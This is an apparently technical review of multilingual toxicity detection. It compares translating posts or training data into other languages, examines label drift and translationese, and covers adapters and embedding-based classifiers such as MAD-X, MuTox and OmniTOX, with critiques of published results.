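The scores in the table cast doubt on this trend. In six languages the best AUC on both routes is below 0.5, so the classifiers ranked harmless posts above toxic ones more often than the reverse. Malayalam has 5,170 test posts, far too many for its AUC of 0.38 to be due to random variation. Four of translation's 13 wins are in these six languages, where winning meant only scoring less far below 0.5. Translation won in nine of the other ten languages with an out-of-distribution score.

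Bell and colleagues do not explain the low scores. One possibility is that the labels for "toxic" and "harmless" were swapped when the data were loaded. A more accurate system would then get a lower AUC, and choosing the highest AUC would pick the worst system. That could explain why toxic-bert, which the researchers call the best English classifier overall, is not in the winning combination for any of the six languages. Five of the six also share a source, a collection of abusive comments in Indian languages called MACD, but the Hebrew posts come from elsewhere.

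These six languages have the least web text of the 12 in the plots, so a fault in their data could distort the trend by making translation look harmful where it helped. Among the ten languages with plausible scores, the gains in the table show no clear relation to the amount of web text. Amharic, which the plots leave out, has the least text of all and the highest score.

The Amharic score of 0.99 also needs checking. It came from translations by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and an English classifier that had not been trained on the dataset. The explanation based on translation quality may still be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

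### Refusals, and a language model as judge

To try to reduce refusals, Bell and colleagues made the fifth translator by further training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general-purpose chat model with safety training, on translation examples. They used a separate program to detect refusals in both versions' output. The original model refused Thai posts far more often than posts in any other language, and the chart for Thai has a scale marked up to 20%. Refusals reached at most a few percent in Hindi, Russian and six European and Turkish datasets, and a fraction of one percent in the remaining eight languages.

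The extra training lowered the refusal rate in every language. Annotators checked samples of the apparent refusals in five languages, and the retrained model had translated every sampled post. The checks also showed that the detector was unreliable where refusals were rare. All the Thai and German cases were real refusals, but only 70% of the Ukrainian and 40% of the Arabic ones were.

AUC improved in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text. In low-resource languages, the original model had rarely refused to translate, so the extra training had few refusals to reduce, and it sometimes made detection worse. Fewer refusals and different translations both affect AUC, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

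In a further test, Llama 3.1 8B was both translator and judge. It labeled each post as toxic or not, once in the original language and once in its own English translation. The researchers compared both results with those of toxic-bert on the same translations, using accuracy because the judge gives only a label. Across all languages, the differences were small. In the low-resource group, translating first improved the judge's accuracy in six of seven languages, and translation followed by toxic-bert was also more accurate in six of seven.

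These wins depend on the doubtful datasets. Amharic and the six languages with scores below chance are the seven with the least web text. If they make up the low-resource group, at least five of the six wins come from data on which no system worked properly. The judge was a small model from 2024, and GPT-4o only translated. The result is a reason to keep a conventional classifier in the comparison, but it doesn't show that large language models in general are poor judges of toxicity.

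### Translate the posts or the training data?

A developer with a translator and English labels can either translate the training data into the target language or translate each post into English. Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, compared the two approaches on six tasks, none of them toxicity detection. They fine-tuned XLM-R on the translated training data, and English-only models on the original English data to classify the translated inputs. Translating the inputs gave the best result on four tasks. Its largest lead was 13.7 points, on a test of common-sense reasoning about cause and effect, because it could use a stronger English model.

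Translating into English scored 1.6 points lower on predicting the star rating of product reviews. A multilingual model is already good at this simpler task, so a stronger English model adds little, and translation errors outweigh the gain. Detecting obscenity is probably similar, since much depends on single words and tone. Training on translated data had a small lead in Ukrainian, which is consistent with this, although the lead was within sampling error. A stronger English model may help more with hate speech that relies on insinuation.

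Translation quality also mattered more for input translation than for translated training data. On natural language inference, replacing the dataset's own translations with better ones raised accuracy by 3.1 points for input translation and by 0.2 to 1.0 points for translated training data. An error in translating an incoming post directly affects the decision about that post, while errors in the training set are spread over many examples.

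Artetxe and colleagues also separated two ways that translation lowers accuracy. Let *A* be the accuracy of a model trained and tested on original English, *B* its accuracy when both the training and test text have been translated into another language and back, and *C* its accuracy when only the test text has. They estimate the accuracy lost because translation removes information as (*A* − *B*)/2, and the accuracy lost because of the mismatch between original and translated text as (*B* − *C*)/2, halving both because the text is translated twice. Lost information accounted for most of the drop, but the effect of the mismatch was not negligible.

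Retraining the classifier on translated text can reduce the mismatch. Adding round-trip translations to the English training data raised accuracy on inference from 79.9% to 85.2%, and on product reviews from 57.6% to 58.8%. None of the classifiers in the 17-language test had seen translated text in training, so they might have gained from this too. *T3L* (2023) uses a translator that passes the classifier "soft" translations, which keep several possible words, so that a developer can train the two together. This approach beat a competitive baseline on three datasets. None of these gains were measured on toxicity.

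The (*A* − *B*)/2 estimate needs only English labels, so a developer could calculate it for toxicity before collecting any native data. Because it would miss slang and slurs that have no English source, the true loss could be larger.

### Lower scores in Portuguese

Kobellarz and Silva were less favourable towards translation and recommend keeping the original text whenever possible. They collected about 129,000 comments on Brazilian news articles from the 2018 election, translated them into English, and scored both versions with Perspective. High scores in Portuguese tended to fall the most after translation, while low scores changed little.

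Three volunteers read samples of 100 comments in Portuguese and chose which of the two scores fitted better, without knowing which was which. They preferred the Portuguese score 57.7% of the time on a random sample, but only 52.0% of the time on a sample of the most toxic comments, where translation had supposedly done the most harm. They often disagreed with one another. The study probably understates the problem of disguised and unusual words, because the researchers automatically corrected spellings and removed comments in which a dictionary recognised fewer than half the words.

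The drop in scores may be due more to Perspective than to the translator. *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 hateful English sentences into Portuguese and checked the results by hand. Perspective scored 34 of them higher in Portuguese, so it seems to have been harsher in that language.

Roy, Suresh and colleagues offer stronger evidence in *Investigating the Effect of Machine-Translation on Automated Classification of Toxic Comments*. They ran Perspective on Wikipedia comments before and after Google translated them into English, and its label changed from toxic to non-toxic for 38.4% of the Portuguese comments. But their published precision and recall imply that Perspective flagged about 64% of the Portuguese comments before translation, while human annotators labelled only about 22% as toxic. After translation it flagged about 26%. More than two-fifths of the flags that disappeared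 must have been false alarms, and the share may be much higher.

Of 3,296 Russian comments that Perspective had rated non-toxic, it rated 636 as toxic after they were translated into English. Many of these new flags may have been correct, because by the same kind of calculation, human annotators had labelled about 750 of the 3,296 comments as toxic. Roy and colleagues, however, present such changes as a danger of translation.

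Lower scores are also compatible with the good results in the 17-language test, because AUC does not depend on a threshold. A moderator who translates posts still needs a threshold chosen for translated text, which requires at least a small sample with native labels.

### Stronger translators

Better translation seems to help. In the 17-language test, the best combination used GPT-4o as the translator for nine of the 11 languages with scores above chance, and NLLB for none. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) also suggests this, from a test of prompted models on 125 Urdu posts. Translating the posts changed 12% to 15% of each model's labels with Google Translate and 19% to 25% with a small version of NLLB. The test measured consistency, not accuracy, so some of the changed labels may have been corrections.

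## What is lost when English training data are translated?

A classifier trained on translated data learns from text and labels that no speaker of the language produced. The practice is common. *Bridging the Culture Gap*, discussed below, cites an estimate that 30% of newly created African datasets are based on translated content.

### Wrong labels and missing examples

Label drift, where a translation no longer fits its English label, was only suspected in the Ukrainian experiment. *Does Machine Translation Impact Offensive Language Identification?* (Dmonte, Satapara and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. Annotators had labelled the English tweet "Oh noes! Tough shit." as offensive. One system translated it into Sinhala as roughly "Oh no!", but the translation kept the offensive label.

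In a coverage failure, every label may be correct, but the data lack the slurs, targets, politics, spelling and register of the target language. For example, the same collection includes a tweet about "crazy liberals". A good Sinhala translation is still an insult, but a classifier learns little from it about how Sinhala speakers insult each other over their own politics.

A better translator could give "Tough shit" a Sinhala equivalent of the same force, so that the original label would still fit in this case. It would not prevent all label drift, because readers in another culture may judge even a faithful translation differently. Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether cultural differences change labels in *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation*, and found drift in translations by modern language models as well as by other systems. Better translation also cannot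 supply insults that the English data never contained.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a test set has 1,000 toxic English comments, and 300 of them become harmless in translation but are still labeled toxic. A perfect classifier flags only the other 700, so its measured recall is 70%. With a precision of 100%, its F1 for the toxic class is 0.82. A worse classifier that also wrongly flags the 300 harmless comments scores 1.00.

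A classifier trained on translated data can learn to flag harmless text, because translation sometimes softens an insult but leaves its toxic label in place. If this happens to 300 of the 1,000 toxic comments in a balanced training set of 2,000, the set then has 1,300 harmless texts, 23% of them labelled toxic. The classifier would mostly ignore those labels if the 300 texts resembled the other harmless ones, but softened insults share words and subjects. Where most texts containing a mild phrase are labelled toxic, the classifier learns to flag the phrase, and it will raise false alarms when people tease each other or grumble.

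The damage also depends on how common toxicity is. About 11% of Jigsaw's comments are toxic, or 110 in every 1,000. If 30% of those lose their toxicity in translation, 33 of the resulting 923 harmless texts are wrongly labelled toxic, fewer than 4% of them. Drift in the other direction can matter more. If translation also made just 1% of the 890 originally harmless comments toxic, about nine toxic texts would be labelled harmless and 77 labelled toxic, so more than a tenth of the toxic texts would train the classifier to let abuse through.

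Coverage failures don't show up on a translated test set, because the words and targets missing from the training data are missing from the test set too. Suppose 40% of the toxic posts that people write in the target language depend on something missing from the translated data. If the classifier catches 20% of those and 85% of the rest, its recall on real posts is 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.59. If better translation raised the 85% to 95%, recall would rise only to 0.65.

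### How much toxicity translators add

*Omnilingual MT* measured added toxicity in 207 languages. It used four systems to translate harmless sentences into and out of English, then scored each source and translation with its own toxicity classifier, OmniTOX. It adjusted the scores for each language's average because OmniTOX rates some languages as more toxic than others. It flagged a translation if it scored higher than its source by more than a set amount and OmniTOX gave it a more than 20% probability of being toxic.

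When the systems translated out of English, the direction used for training data, 0.04% to 0.07% of their output was flagged. At that rate, 1,000 harmless comments would yield less than one toxic translation. When the systems translated into English, 0.25% to 1.10% of their output was flagged.

The low rates of added toxicity in translations out of English could partly reflect what OmniTOX can recognise. The classifier averages an AUC of 0.86 across 30 languages, so it can miss toxic text, and a slur it doesn't recognise won't raise the score. It flags more when the output is English, the language with the most labelled data. The translation systems may also add more toxicity when translating into English, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

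The developers conclude that the translation systems "reliably preserve the toxicity profile" of the source, but their test supports this only for harmless text. Harmless sentences have no toxicity to lose, so the test does not measure how often translation makes an insult milder, which is the error that causes most label drift in a toxic training set.

### The favourable case: Finnish

Translated training data has worked best in Finnish. In *Toxicity Detection in Finnish Using Machine Translation*, Eskelinen, Silvala and colleagues (2023) translated Jigsaw's 223,549 English comments with the commercial service DeepL for less than $100. They kept Jigsaw's broad definition of toxicity and its six labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. Their main classifier was FinBERT, an encoder pre-trained on Finnish, which they compared with XLM-R-large.

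The scores below are micro F1, which pools the decisions on all six labels. In the first four rows, the test set consists of translated or original Jigsaw comments.

| Classifier and training data | Test | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original English | English | 0.69 |
| FinBERT, translated Finnish | Translated Finnish | 0.66 |
| XLM-R, translated Finnish | Translated Finnish | 0.65 |
| XLM-R, original English | Translated Finnish | 0.57 |
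| FinBERT, translated Finnish | Native Finnish | 0.58 |
| XLM-R, original English | Native Finnish | 0.45 |

Translating the training data raised F1 on translated comments from 0.57 to 0.65 with the same encoder. FinBERT did nearly as well with translations from the free system Opus-MT (0.65) as with translations from DeepL (0.66).

To see how much information was lost in translation, the researchers translated the Finnish comments back into English, trained BERT on the result and tested it on the original English. F1 fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and recall from 0.81 to 0.77. Most of the information that marks a comment as toxic therefore remained after two translations.

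Back-translation is less sensitive to changes in how harsh a comment is, because a translator going back to English may choose a harsh phrase again and hide the change. DeepL translated "You little son of a bitch" as *Senkin pikku paskiainen*, which Eskelinen and colleagues consider milder and which Finns can even use affectionately. The classifier still labelled the Finnish version an insult, obscene and toxic, and missed only "severe toxicity", so a filter that only checks for toxicity would have lost nothing. Finnish speakers did not relabel the translated comments, so the study doesn't show how many drifted further than this one.

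### Comments that Finns wrote

The native test data came from Suomi24, Finland's largest discussion forum. An earlier FinBERT classifier scored 945,867 comments, and for each label the researchers drew 50 comments from each of ten score bands, from 0.0–0.1 up to 0.9–1.0. Three native speakers then annotated each batch for that one label. All three agreed on only about 63% of the comments. The researchers dropped the comments that were still disputed after discussion, which left 2,260.

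FinBERT's lead over XLM-R, 0.58 to 0.45, is the main evidence that translated data help on real Finnish posts. The two classifiers differ in their encoder as well as their training data, so translation may not explain the whole lead. The encoder made almost no difference on translated comments, but FinBERT, which was pre-trained only on Finnish, could have a larger advantage on forum slang. A score on the real posts for XLM-R trained on the translations would have separated the two effects, but the researchers don't report one.

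Both scores are also low for this test. Of the 2,260 comments, 669 have the positive label, so a program that gave every comment that label would have an F1 of 0.46 and a precision of 0.30. XLM-R's F1 was no higher, but its precision of 0.50 shows that it had learned something.

The even sampling across score bands filled the test with comments that the earlier classifier had scored with low confidence. When Eskelinen and colleagues weighted the results by the real size of each band, FinBERT's score rose to 0.67, matching its score on translated comments. They take this to confirm that the classifier works on native text. But the weighting favours comments that an earlier version of the same classifier scored with high confidence. It also left XLM-R's precision, recall and F1 unchanged to two decimals, which is unlikely if the researchers applied it to both models.

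FinBERT's recall was 0.82 for obscenity and 0.79 for general toxicity, but only 0.47 for insults and 0.32 for identity attacks. A coverage failure would produce this pattern, since swear words have equivalents in most languages, while attacks on groups depend on which groups are targeted locally. But the classifier was already weak on identity attacks in the translated test, where it gave no label to 57% of the comments that annotators had marked only as identity attacks.

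Faults in the English data can also survive translation. FinBERT flagged a Finnish comment asking "Are you possibly gay?" as toxic, though the annotators had not marked it as an identity attack. The researchers think the model associates the word "gay" with toxicity, much as Perspective did in English.

### Larger losses in Marathi and Sinhala

Dmonte and colleagues compared native and translated data as both training and test sets. They used three open-source systems for each language to translate OLID into Hindi, Marathi and Sinhala. OLID is a collection of 14,100 English tweets in which "offensive" covers everything from profanity to hate speech. Their native collections had 4,665 training posts in Hindi, 2,499 in Marathi and 7,500 in Sinhala. They fine-tuned four encoders on each training set. The table gives the best macro F1 in each condition.

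| Training data | Test data | Hindi | Marathi | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | Native | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Translated | Native | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Translated | Translated | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Native | Translated | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

On native posts, classifiers trained on translated English data scored lower than those trained on native data, by 2 points in Hindi, 9 in Marathi and 14 in Sinhala. Only the Hindi gap is within sampling error, for a test of 1,318 posts. The comparison slightly favours translation, because its score is the best of twelve combinations of encoder and translator, while the native score is the best of four encoders. The translated data also had more examples. OLID's training set is more than five times the size of the Marathi one, but the Marathi set still produced the better classifier.

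The native classifiers had an advantage because their training and test posts came from the same collection. Differences in labelling rules are a less likely cause of the gap. The Marathi and Sinhala collections follow OLID's scheme. The Hindi collection used a different scheme, which the researchers mapped onto OLID's, yet Hindi has the smallest gap.

Classifiers trained on native posts did much worse on translated tweets. They scored 0.53 in Marathi and Sinhala, where a classifier that never flagged anything would score 0.42. Dmonte and colleagues attribute this to mistranslation and cultural differences. Mistranslation can't be the whole explanation, because classifiers trained on translations scored above 0.70 on the same tests, so the translated tweets still contained usable information. A few thousand Marathi training posts probably included few insults of the kind Americans exchange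 over politics, which would be the reverse of the coverage problem with translated English data. The classifiers trained on translations may also have learned labels that no longer fit the translated text, which would raise their scores only on these tests.

Replacing a poor translator raised the best classifier's score, but once a translator was adequate, a better one did little. All four encoders trained on Opus-MT's Marathi translations scored 0.402 on native posts, the same as a classifier that never flags anything. In one printed example, Opus-MT translates "She is beautiful" into the Marathi for "Her mother is beautiful". Switching to M2M-100 raised the best score to 0.80, while NLLB, whose translations the researchers rate highest, gave 0.79. In Sinhala, the best score with each of the three translators was between 0.66 and 0.69, far below the 0.83 achieved with native training data.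 XLM-R was an exception, as it continued to gain from NLLB in all three languages.

### Unlabelled native text fills some of the gap

Bernice, an encoder pre-trained on tweets, was the best encoder for translated data in all three languages. In Hindi it scored 0.83, while XLM-R scored 0.74. Both learned from the same translated labelled data, so the difference came from the encoders. Pre-training on tweets probably helped Bernice connect translated insults with the ones people actually type.

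In a more controlled experiment, Velasco and Roque (2025, *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*) pre-trained small language models from scratch, some on native Indonesian and others on English machine-translated into Indonesian. To test toxicity detection, they fine-tuned all the models on the same translated English tweets, labelled as hateful, "rough" or clean, and tested them on native Indonesian. Models pre-trained on translated text and then a billion word fragments of native text often matched or beat models trained on 4.3 billion native fragments on other tasks, but not on toxicity detection. Velasco and Roque conclude that toxicity detection needs more exposure to native text.

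They attribute this to cultural nuance, but register could explain it equally well. Half of the English text they translated came from educational web pages and another tenth from Wikipedia, and both sources contain few insults. Translated forum arguments might have worked better. The toxicity test covers only Indonesian, and the largest model had 774 million parameters, so the result is suggestive but may not hold for other languages or larger models.

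### How translated text misleads a classifier

Translation leaves traces in vocabulary and grammar that linguists call translationese. Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original text, and it keeps some patterns of the source language. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) showed in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* that these traces can make training on translated data look more useful than it is.

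In a study of natural language inference, XLM-R was tested on Spanish examples that professionals had translated from English. It scored 85.5% after training on the original English data and 87.5% after training on a machine translation of that data into Spanish. Native annotators then wrote a new Spanish test of 2,490 examples, based on text from Spanish websites. On this test, XLM-R scored 81.0% after training on English and 81.3% after training on the Spanish translation. Training on a machine translation into Finnish gave 81.1% on the same test. Nearly all the benefit of the Spanish translation on the first test had therefore come from matching translated test data rather than from learning Spanish.

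The cause in that task was that the translator handled the two sentences of a pair separately, so a word they shared in English might be translated differently in each. A model trained on such pairs relied less on shared words. On English cases designed so that relying on shared words gives the wrong answer, the accuracy of RoBERTa, an English encoder, rose from 64.9% to 80.6% after training on text translated into Finnish and back. On cases that depend on antonyms, its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.6%.

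Translation can probably narrow the range of insults a toxicity classifier learns. If a translator renders "idiot", "moron" and "imbecile" with the same word, the classifier learns that word well but is never trained on the alternatives that native speakers prefer. It would then do well on a translated test and miss insults in real posts.

Translationese can also become a direct cue for the label, but only if it is more common in one class than in the other. When every training text is a translation, translationese doesn't help a classifier separate toxic text from harmless text. But if a developer combines translated toxic comments with harmless native posts, which are easy to collect, the classifier can learn to label translated text as toxic and native text as harmless, and miss abuse in native posts. Using the same ratio of native to translated text in both classes removes the cue.

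In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) fine-tuned XLM-R and a similar encoder to tell machine translations from human ones. Both encoders were accurate on text from the same legislative source and translation systems as their training data, but much less accurate on text from other sources and systems. An encoder that can separate two kinds of translation can presumably also separate translations from posts originally written in the target language.

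Text that a language model writes directly in the target language also shows traces of translation. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on speeches from the European Parliament to distinguish original from translated text, using features such as sentence length and the frequency of common words. It was more than 99% accurate in German and Spanish. They then asked two models to write similar speeches. The classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's German output as translated, and 37.6% of Llama 3.3's. The Spanish figures were 56.6% and 34.7%.

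Some of this may be the general style of language models, because the classifier also flagged some of their English output. But with a stricter selection of native speakers' speeches, it flagged almost none of the English and still flagged German 18 to 26 percentage points more often. The models' output showed less translationese in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, possibly because they had seen less translated text in Greek and Pashto. The problem could therefore be smaller for under-represented languages than for German, although the Pashto classifier was only 87.5% accurate. Parliamentary speeches are also very different from online abuse, and nobody has measured how much this kind of translationese harms a toxicity classifier.

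### Repairs

Relabelling a sample of translated comments measures label drift directly, but annotators also need to relabel the English originals so that ordinary disagreement isn't mistaken for drift. For *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), a translated natural language inference dataset, four bilingual annotators relabelled 100 examples in each language. They matched the original labels on only 71% of the English examples, so if they had relabelled only the Burmese, the developers might have blamed translation for existing disagreements. With the English baseline, the developers found only a small amount of label change.

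For toxicity, the sample should consist mostly of comments labelled toxic, since a random sample would contain few of them. If 30 of 100 of these comments are harmless in translation, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a serious problem from a minor one.

Relabelling the whole translated training set is harder to justify. The toxic half of the Ukrainian translated corpus has about 12,300 comments, four times as many texts as the set of native tweets used to train the classifier that performed best on native tweets. If native speakers have to read thousands of texts, they may as well label posts originally written in their own language, which would also fill gaps in coverage.

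A native speaker can restore an insult's force by correcting the machine's translation. This post-editing takes longer than labelling, and the comment is still about an American election or a dispute between Wikipedia editors. It also doesn't reliably remove translationese. Yemanberhan and colleagues cite earlier work that found an "exacerbated" form of it in edited machine translations. Post-editing therefore makes most sense for the kinds of comments whose labels change when a translated sample is relabelled, such as those built around a few badly translated swear words.

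Automatic filters are cheaper but can miss important errors. Dmonte and colleagues used a program to estimate the quality of each translation. The Sinhala "Oh no!" scored 0.702, the highest of their three Sinhala examples, and "Her mother is beautiful" scored highest of the three Marathi ones. A filter based on these scores would have kept both. A more relevant filter would translate each toxic comment back into English and drop it if an English classifier no longer flagged it. That would remove some translations whose meaning had changed, but it would also tend to discard comments with unusual slang, which translate worst, and so narrow the coverage further.

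Simplifying the English before translation causes a similar loss. Velasco and Roque had a language model rewrite their English text in plainer words, which should make it easier to translate. The number of distinct words fell from 12.7 million to 9.6 million, and models trained on the translations became worse at predicting native text.

Another filter would look for translated text among supposedly native posts, so that the two aren't mixed unevenly. Prompted language models do this poorly: in tests by Yemanberhan and colleagues, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 recognised between 14% and 46% of machine translations into Swahili when given no examples. The fine-tuned encoders did better, particularly on passages of up to 300 tokens, but most social-media posts are much shorter.

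Only new content can repair coverage, and a language model can supply some of it by localising translated examples, which means replacing foreign names, places and customs with local ones. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025) did this for mathematical word problems in low-resource languages. It recommends the localised problems for enlarging a training set but cautions that their meaning is not fully reliable. Hate speech is harder to localise because changing the target of an insult can change its label, whereas changing a name in a word problem doesn't affect the answer. A stereotype about one group may make no sense when applied to another, and the labelling scheme may not protect the new group.

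A model can also write toxic examples from scratch in the target language. This avoids the English subject matter, but the examples can include only slurs and targets that the model learned in training. Models that refuse to rewrite the most toxic posts may also refuse to compose them. The output may also contain translationese that reviewers don't notice. In a small sample, Valentini and colleagues' German annotator marked none of the Gemini sentences as translated, although the automatic classifier had flagged most of Gemini's German texts as translations.

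Native speakers would still have to check the labels and say which insults are missing. Generated text is therefore most useful for filling gaps they have already found, such as a slur that appears in only a few collected posts. The model can write many sentences containing that slur, including harmless ones that quote or condemn it, and the speakers can reject those that nobody would write.

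## How far do adapters and shared multilingual representations carry a classifier?

A multilingual encoder lets a developer skip translation, because it gives sentences with similar meanings similar numbers in different languages. This works fairly well for languages with plenty of raw text. A small classifier trained on toxicity labels only in English and Spanish averaged an AUC of 0.82 over 30 languages, including those two. There is much less evidence for languages with little text. In African languages, extra pre-training on unlabelled social-media posts and news has improved hate-speech classifiers by a few points, but those classifiers still needed native labels.

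### Why English labels can work elsewhere

A classifier's output layer multiplies the encoder's numbers by weights learned from labelled posts and adds the results. Suppose the encoder gave each post only two numbers, and English training led the output layer to subtract the second from the first and flag any post scoring above 0.5. An English insult at (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.7. If pre-training has placed the Ukrainian equivalent nearby, at (0.8, 0.2), it scores 0.6, and the classifier flags it without training on any labelled Ukrainian posts.

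After pre-training on very little Oromo, the encoder might place the Oromo equivalent at (0.5, 0.3). The classifier would score it 0.2 and miss it, even if every harmless Oromo post scored lower.

An encoder trained on little text in a language has few contexts from which to learn what a word means, especially a slang word. Languages also share a fixed number of parameters, so adding more of them to a model of the same size can make it worse, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. The shared vocabulary also fits languages with little text poorly and tends to split their words into many short fragments. *Multilingual Language Model Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, a study of African languages, reports a large drop in performance for languages missing from pre-training.

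### Adapters, step by step

*MAD-X* (Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues, 2020) gives under-represented languages extra capacity without retraining the whole encoder. One of its examples transfers a task from English to Quechua.

They first freeze XLM-R and insert a small trainable layer, called a language adapter, into each of its layers. They train one set of adapters on unlabelled text from English Wikipedia and another on unlabelled text from Quechua Wikipedia, using the same method that was used to pre-train XLM-R.

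Next they place a task adapter on top of each English language adapter and train only the task adapters on labelled English data. To classify Quechua text, they replace the English language adapters with the Quechua ones and keep the task adapters. This swap depends on the encoder staying frozen, because the Quechua adapters would no longer fit an encoder that English training had changed.

Each adapter squeezes the encoder's numbers through a narrow bottleneck and expands them again:

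adapter(*h*, *r*) = *U* · ReLU(*D* · *h*) + *r*

Here *h* is the list of 768 numbers that represents a word fragment at that layer. For a task adapter, the matrix *D* reduces the list to 48 numbers, ReLU replaces any negative ones with zero, and the matrix *U* expands the result back to 768. The term *r* is the layer's output just before a normalising step. Because *r* is added back, the adapter has to learn only a correction.

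*D* and *U* each contain 768 × 48 = 36,864 parameters, or 73,728 together. Over the 12 layers of XLM-R-base, they total 884,736, about 0.3% of the encoder's 270 million. The language adapters have a wider bottleneck of 384 numbers, so they have eight times as many parameters, about 7.1 million. Pfeiffer and colleagues also add an "invertible" adapter of about 0.3 million parameters, which adjusts the representations of the word fragments themselves to suit the language.

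The adapters have about 8.25 million parameters in total. Since one task adapter serves every language, each further language adds about 7.4 million, whereas a separately fine-tuned copy of the encoder would add 270 million.

### Where the gain comes from

Pfeiffer and colleagues tested the method mainly on recognising the names of people, places and organisations. With English as the source, XLM-R averaged an F1 of 44.2 out of 100 over 16 target languages. A task adapter alone scored 44.5, adding language adapters raised this to 52.3, and the full method reached 55.0.

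Most of that gain seems to come from the unlabelled text rather than from the adapters. When the researchers instead continued pre-training the whole encoder on the target language's Wikipedia and then fine-tuned it on English labels, it scored 54.8. Continuing on English Wikipedia lowered the score to 39.5. Adapters had a clearer lead in the average over all 16 source languages, at 38.2 against 35.2. On question answering in 11 mostly well-resourced languages, they only matched ordinary XLM-R.

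None of the tests involved toxicity. The name-recognition data came from Wikipedia, the same kind of text the language adapters had been trained on. That advantage would disappear on social media.

### Does encyclopaedic text leave out the insults?

The adapters scored poorly on the crowd-labelled Ukrainian tweets, but they also came last on Ukrainian inference, which hardly depends on insults, so the transfer had a problem beyond toxic vocabulary. Missing vocabulary may still have contributed to the weak toxicity score. A language adapter trained on Wikipedia sees plenty of grammar and formal vocabulary but few insults and almost no slang, and the Ukrainian adapter would have had the same gaps if it was also trained on Wikipedia.

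A direct test would train two language adapters for the same language, one on Wikipedia and the other on an equal amount of social-media text, and combine each with the same English task adapter. If the main problem were the lack of insults in Wikipedia text, the social-media adapter would do much better than the Wikipedia adapter on toxic posts and about as well on formal text.

The closest available experiment changes the whole encoder instead. *AfroXLMR-Social* (Belay, Azime and colleagues, 2025) starts from AfroXLMR, a version of XLM-R already adapted to African languages. It continues pre-training on 3.56 million unlabelled sentences from X and news sites, then fine-tunes the model on native hate-speech labels from AfriHate. Average F1 over 14 languages rose from 65.2 to 69.8, although other tables in the paper give different averages.

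Much of the increase comes from Yorùbá, where the score rose from 53.4 to 77.9. Without Yorùbá, the average gain is about three points. The jump may be due to chance variation in training, because when Belay and colleagues adapted the model further, it scored only 54.8 in Yorùbá. Scores in Hausa, Somali and Swahili fell slightly.

A gain of about three points is still useful because it required no extra labelling. The encoder can learn from unlabelled text that an unfamiliar slur appears in the same contexts as a familiar one, though the classifier still needs labels to learn which posts count as hateful. A few labelled examples of the familiar slur may then be enough for it to classify posts containing either slur.

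The experiment doesn't show that unlabelled posts can replace native labels, since every classifier was fine-tuned on native labels. The baseline also received no extra text, so some of the gain could have come from any additional text in these languages. The Indonesian experiments by Velasco and Roque also leave open whether informal language matters most.

A developer could combine the two methods by adapting the encoder first and then adding adapters. *Adapting Pre-trained Language Models to African Languages via Multilingual Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Alabi et al., 2022) continued pre-training on many African languages at once. The resulting model nearly matched a separate model for each language while using much less disk space, and it improved zero-shot transfer with methods that train only a few parameters. The tasks were named entity recognition, news topic classification and sentiment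 classification, so the benefit for hate-speech detection is still a guess.

### Classifiers on fixed sentence embeddings

Another approach leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its output. The encoder turns each sentence into a sentence embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Unlike XLM-R, the encoders in the next two classifiers were trained on translations, which directly encouraged similar embeddings for sentences with the same meaning.

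In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) built an early classifier of this kind on embeddings from SONAR, an encoder that covers 200 languages in text. Native-level annotators labeled short spoken utterances, 20,000 each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. The definition of toxicity covers profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, and threats or bullying.

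Trained only on English and Spanish labels, MuTox averaged an AUC of 0.78 on transcribed speech in the other languages. Adding training labels in those languages raised the average to 0.80. Each language contributed only about 1,200 to 1,500 training utterances, of which as few as 39 were toxic, so this is a weak test of how much such labels help.

The scores did not consistently rise with the amount of text available in a language. Without native labels, MuTox scored 0.90 in Finnish, 0.66 in Swahili and 0.60 in Italian. Adding native labels raised the Italian score by 0.09 but the Swahili score by only 0.01.

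OmniTOX, the classifier that *Omnilingual MT* used to measure added toxicity, has much the same design but uses newer embeddings from OmniSONAR. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) first trained the OmniSONAR encoder on 200 languages, then extended it to about 4,200 language varieties by training a "student" encoder to give each sentence nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gave its translation. They also trained the student to place each sentence closer to its own translation than to other sentences.

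The OmniTOX classifier reduces the 1,024 numbers in an embedding to 512, then 128, then a single score. It has about 590,000 parameters and trains in five minutes on one graphics processor, once the embeddings are ready. The table compares it with MuTox and two intermediate versions on 30 languages.

| Classifier | Embeddings | Languages with labels | Mean AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuTox | SONAR | 30 | 0.798 | 0.645–0.949 |
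| MuTox design | OmniSONAR | 30 | 0.854 | 0.682–0.975 |
| MuTox design | OmniSONAR | English, Spanish | 0.821 | 0.623–0.974 |
| OmniTOX | OmniSONAR | 30 | 0.860 | 0.664–0.972 |

OmniTOX beat MuTox in 28 of the 30 languages. Replacing the embeddings accounted for about 90% of the improvement, and redesigning the classifier added little. With the new embeddings, a classifier trained only on English and Spanish labels beat the MuTox classifier trained on all 30 languages. Adding labels from the other 28 languages still raised the mean from 0.821 to 0.854.

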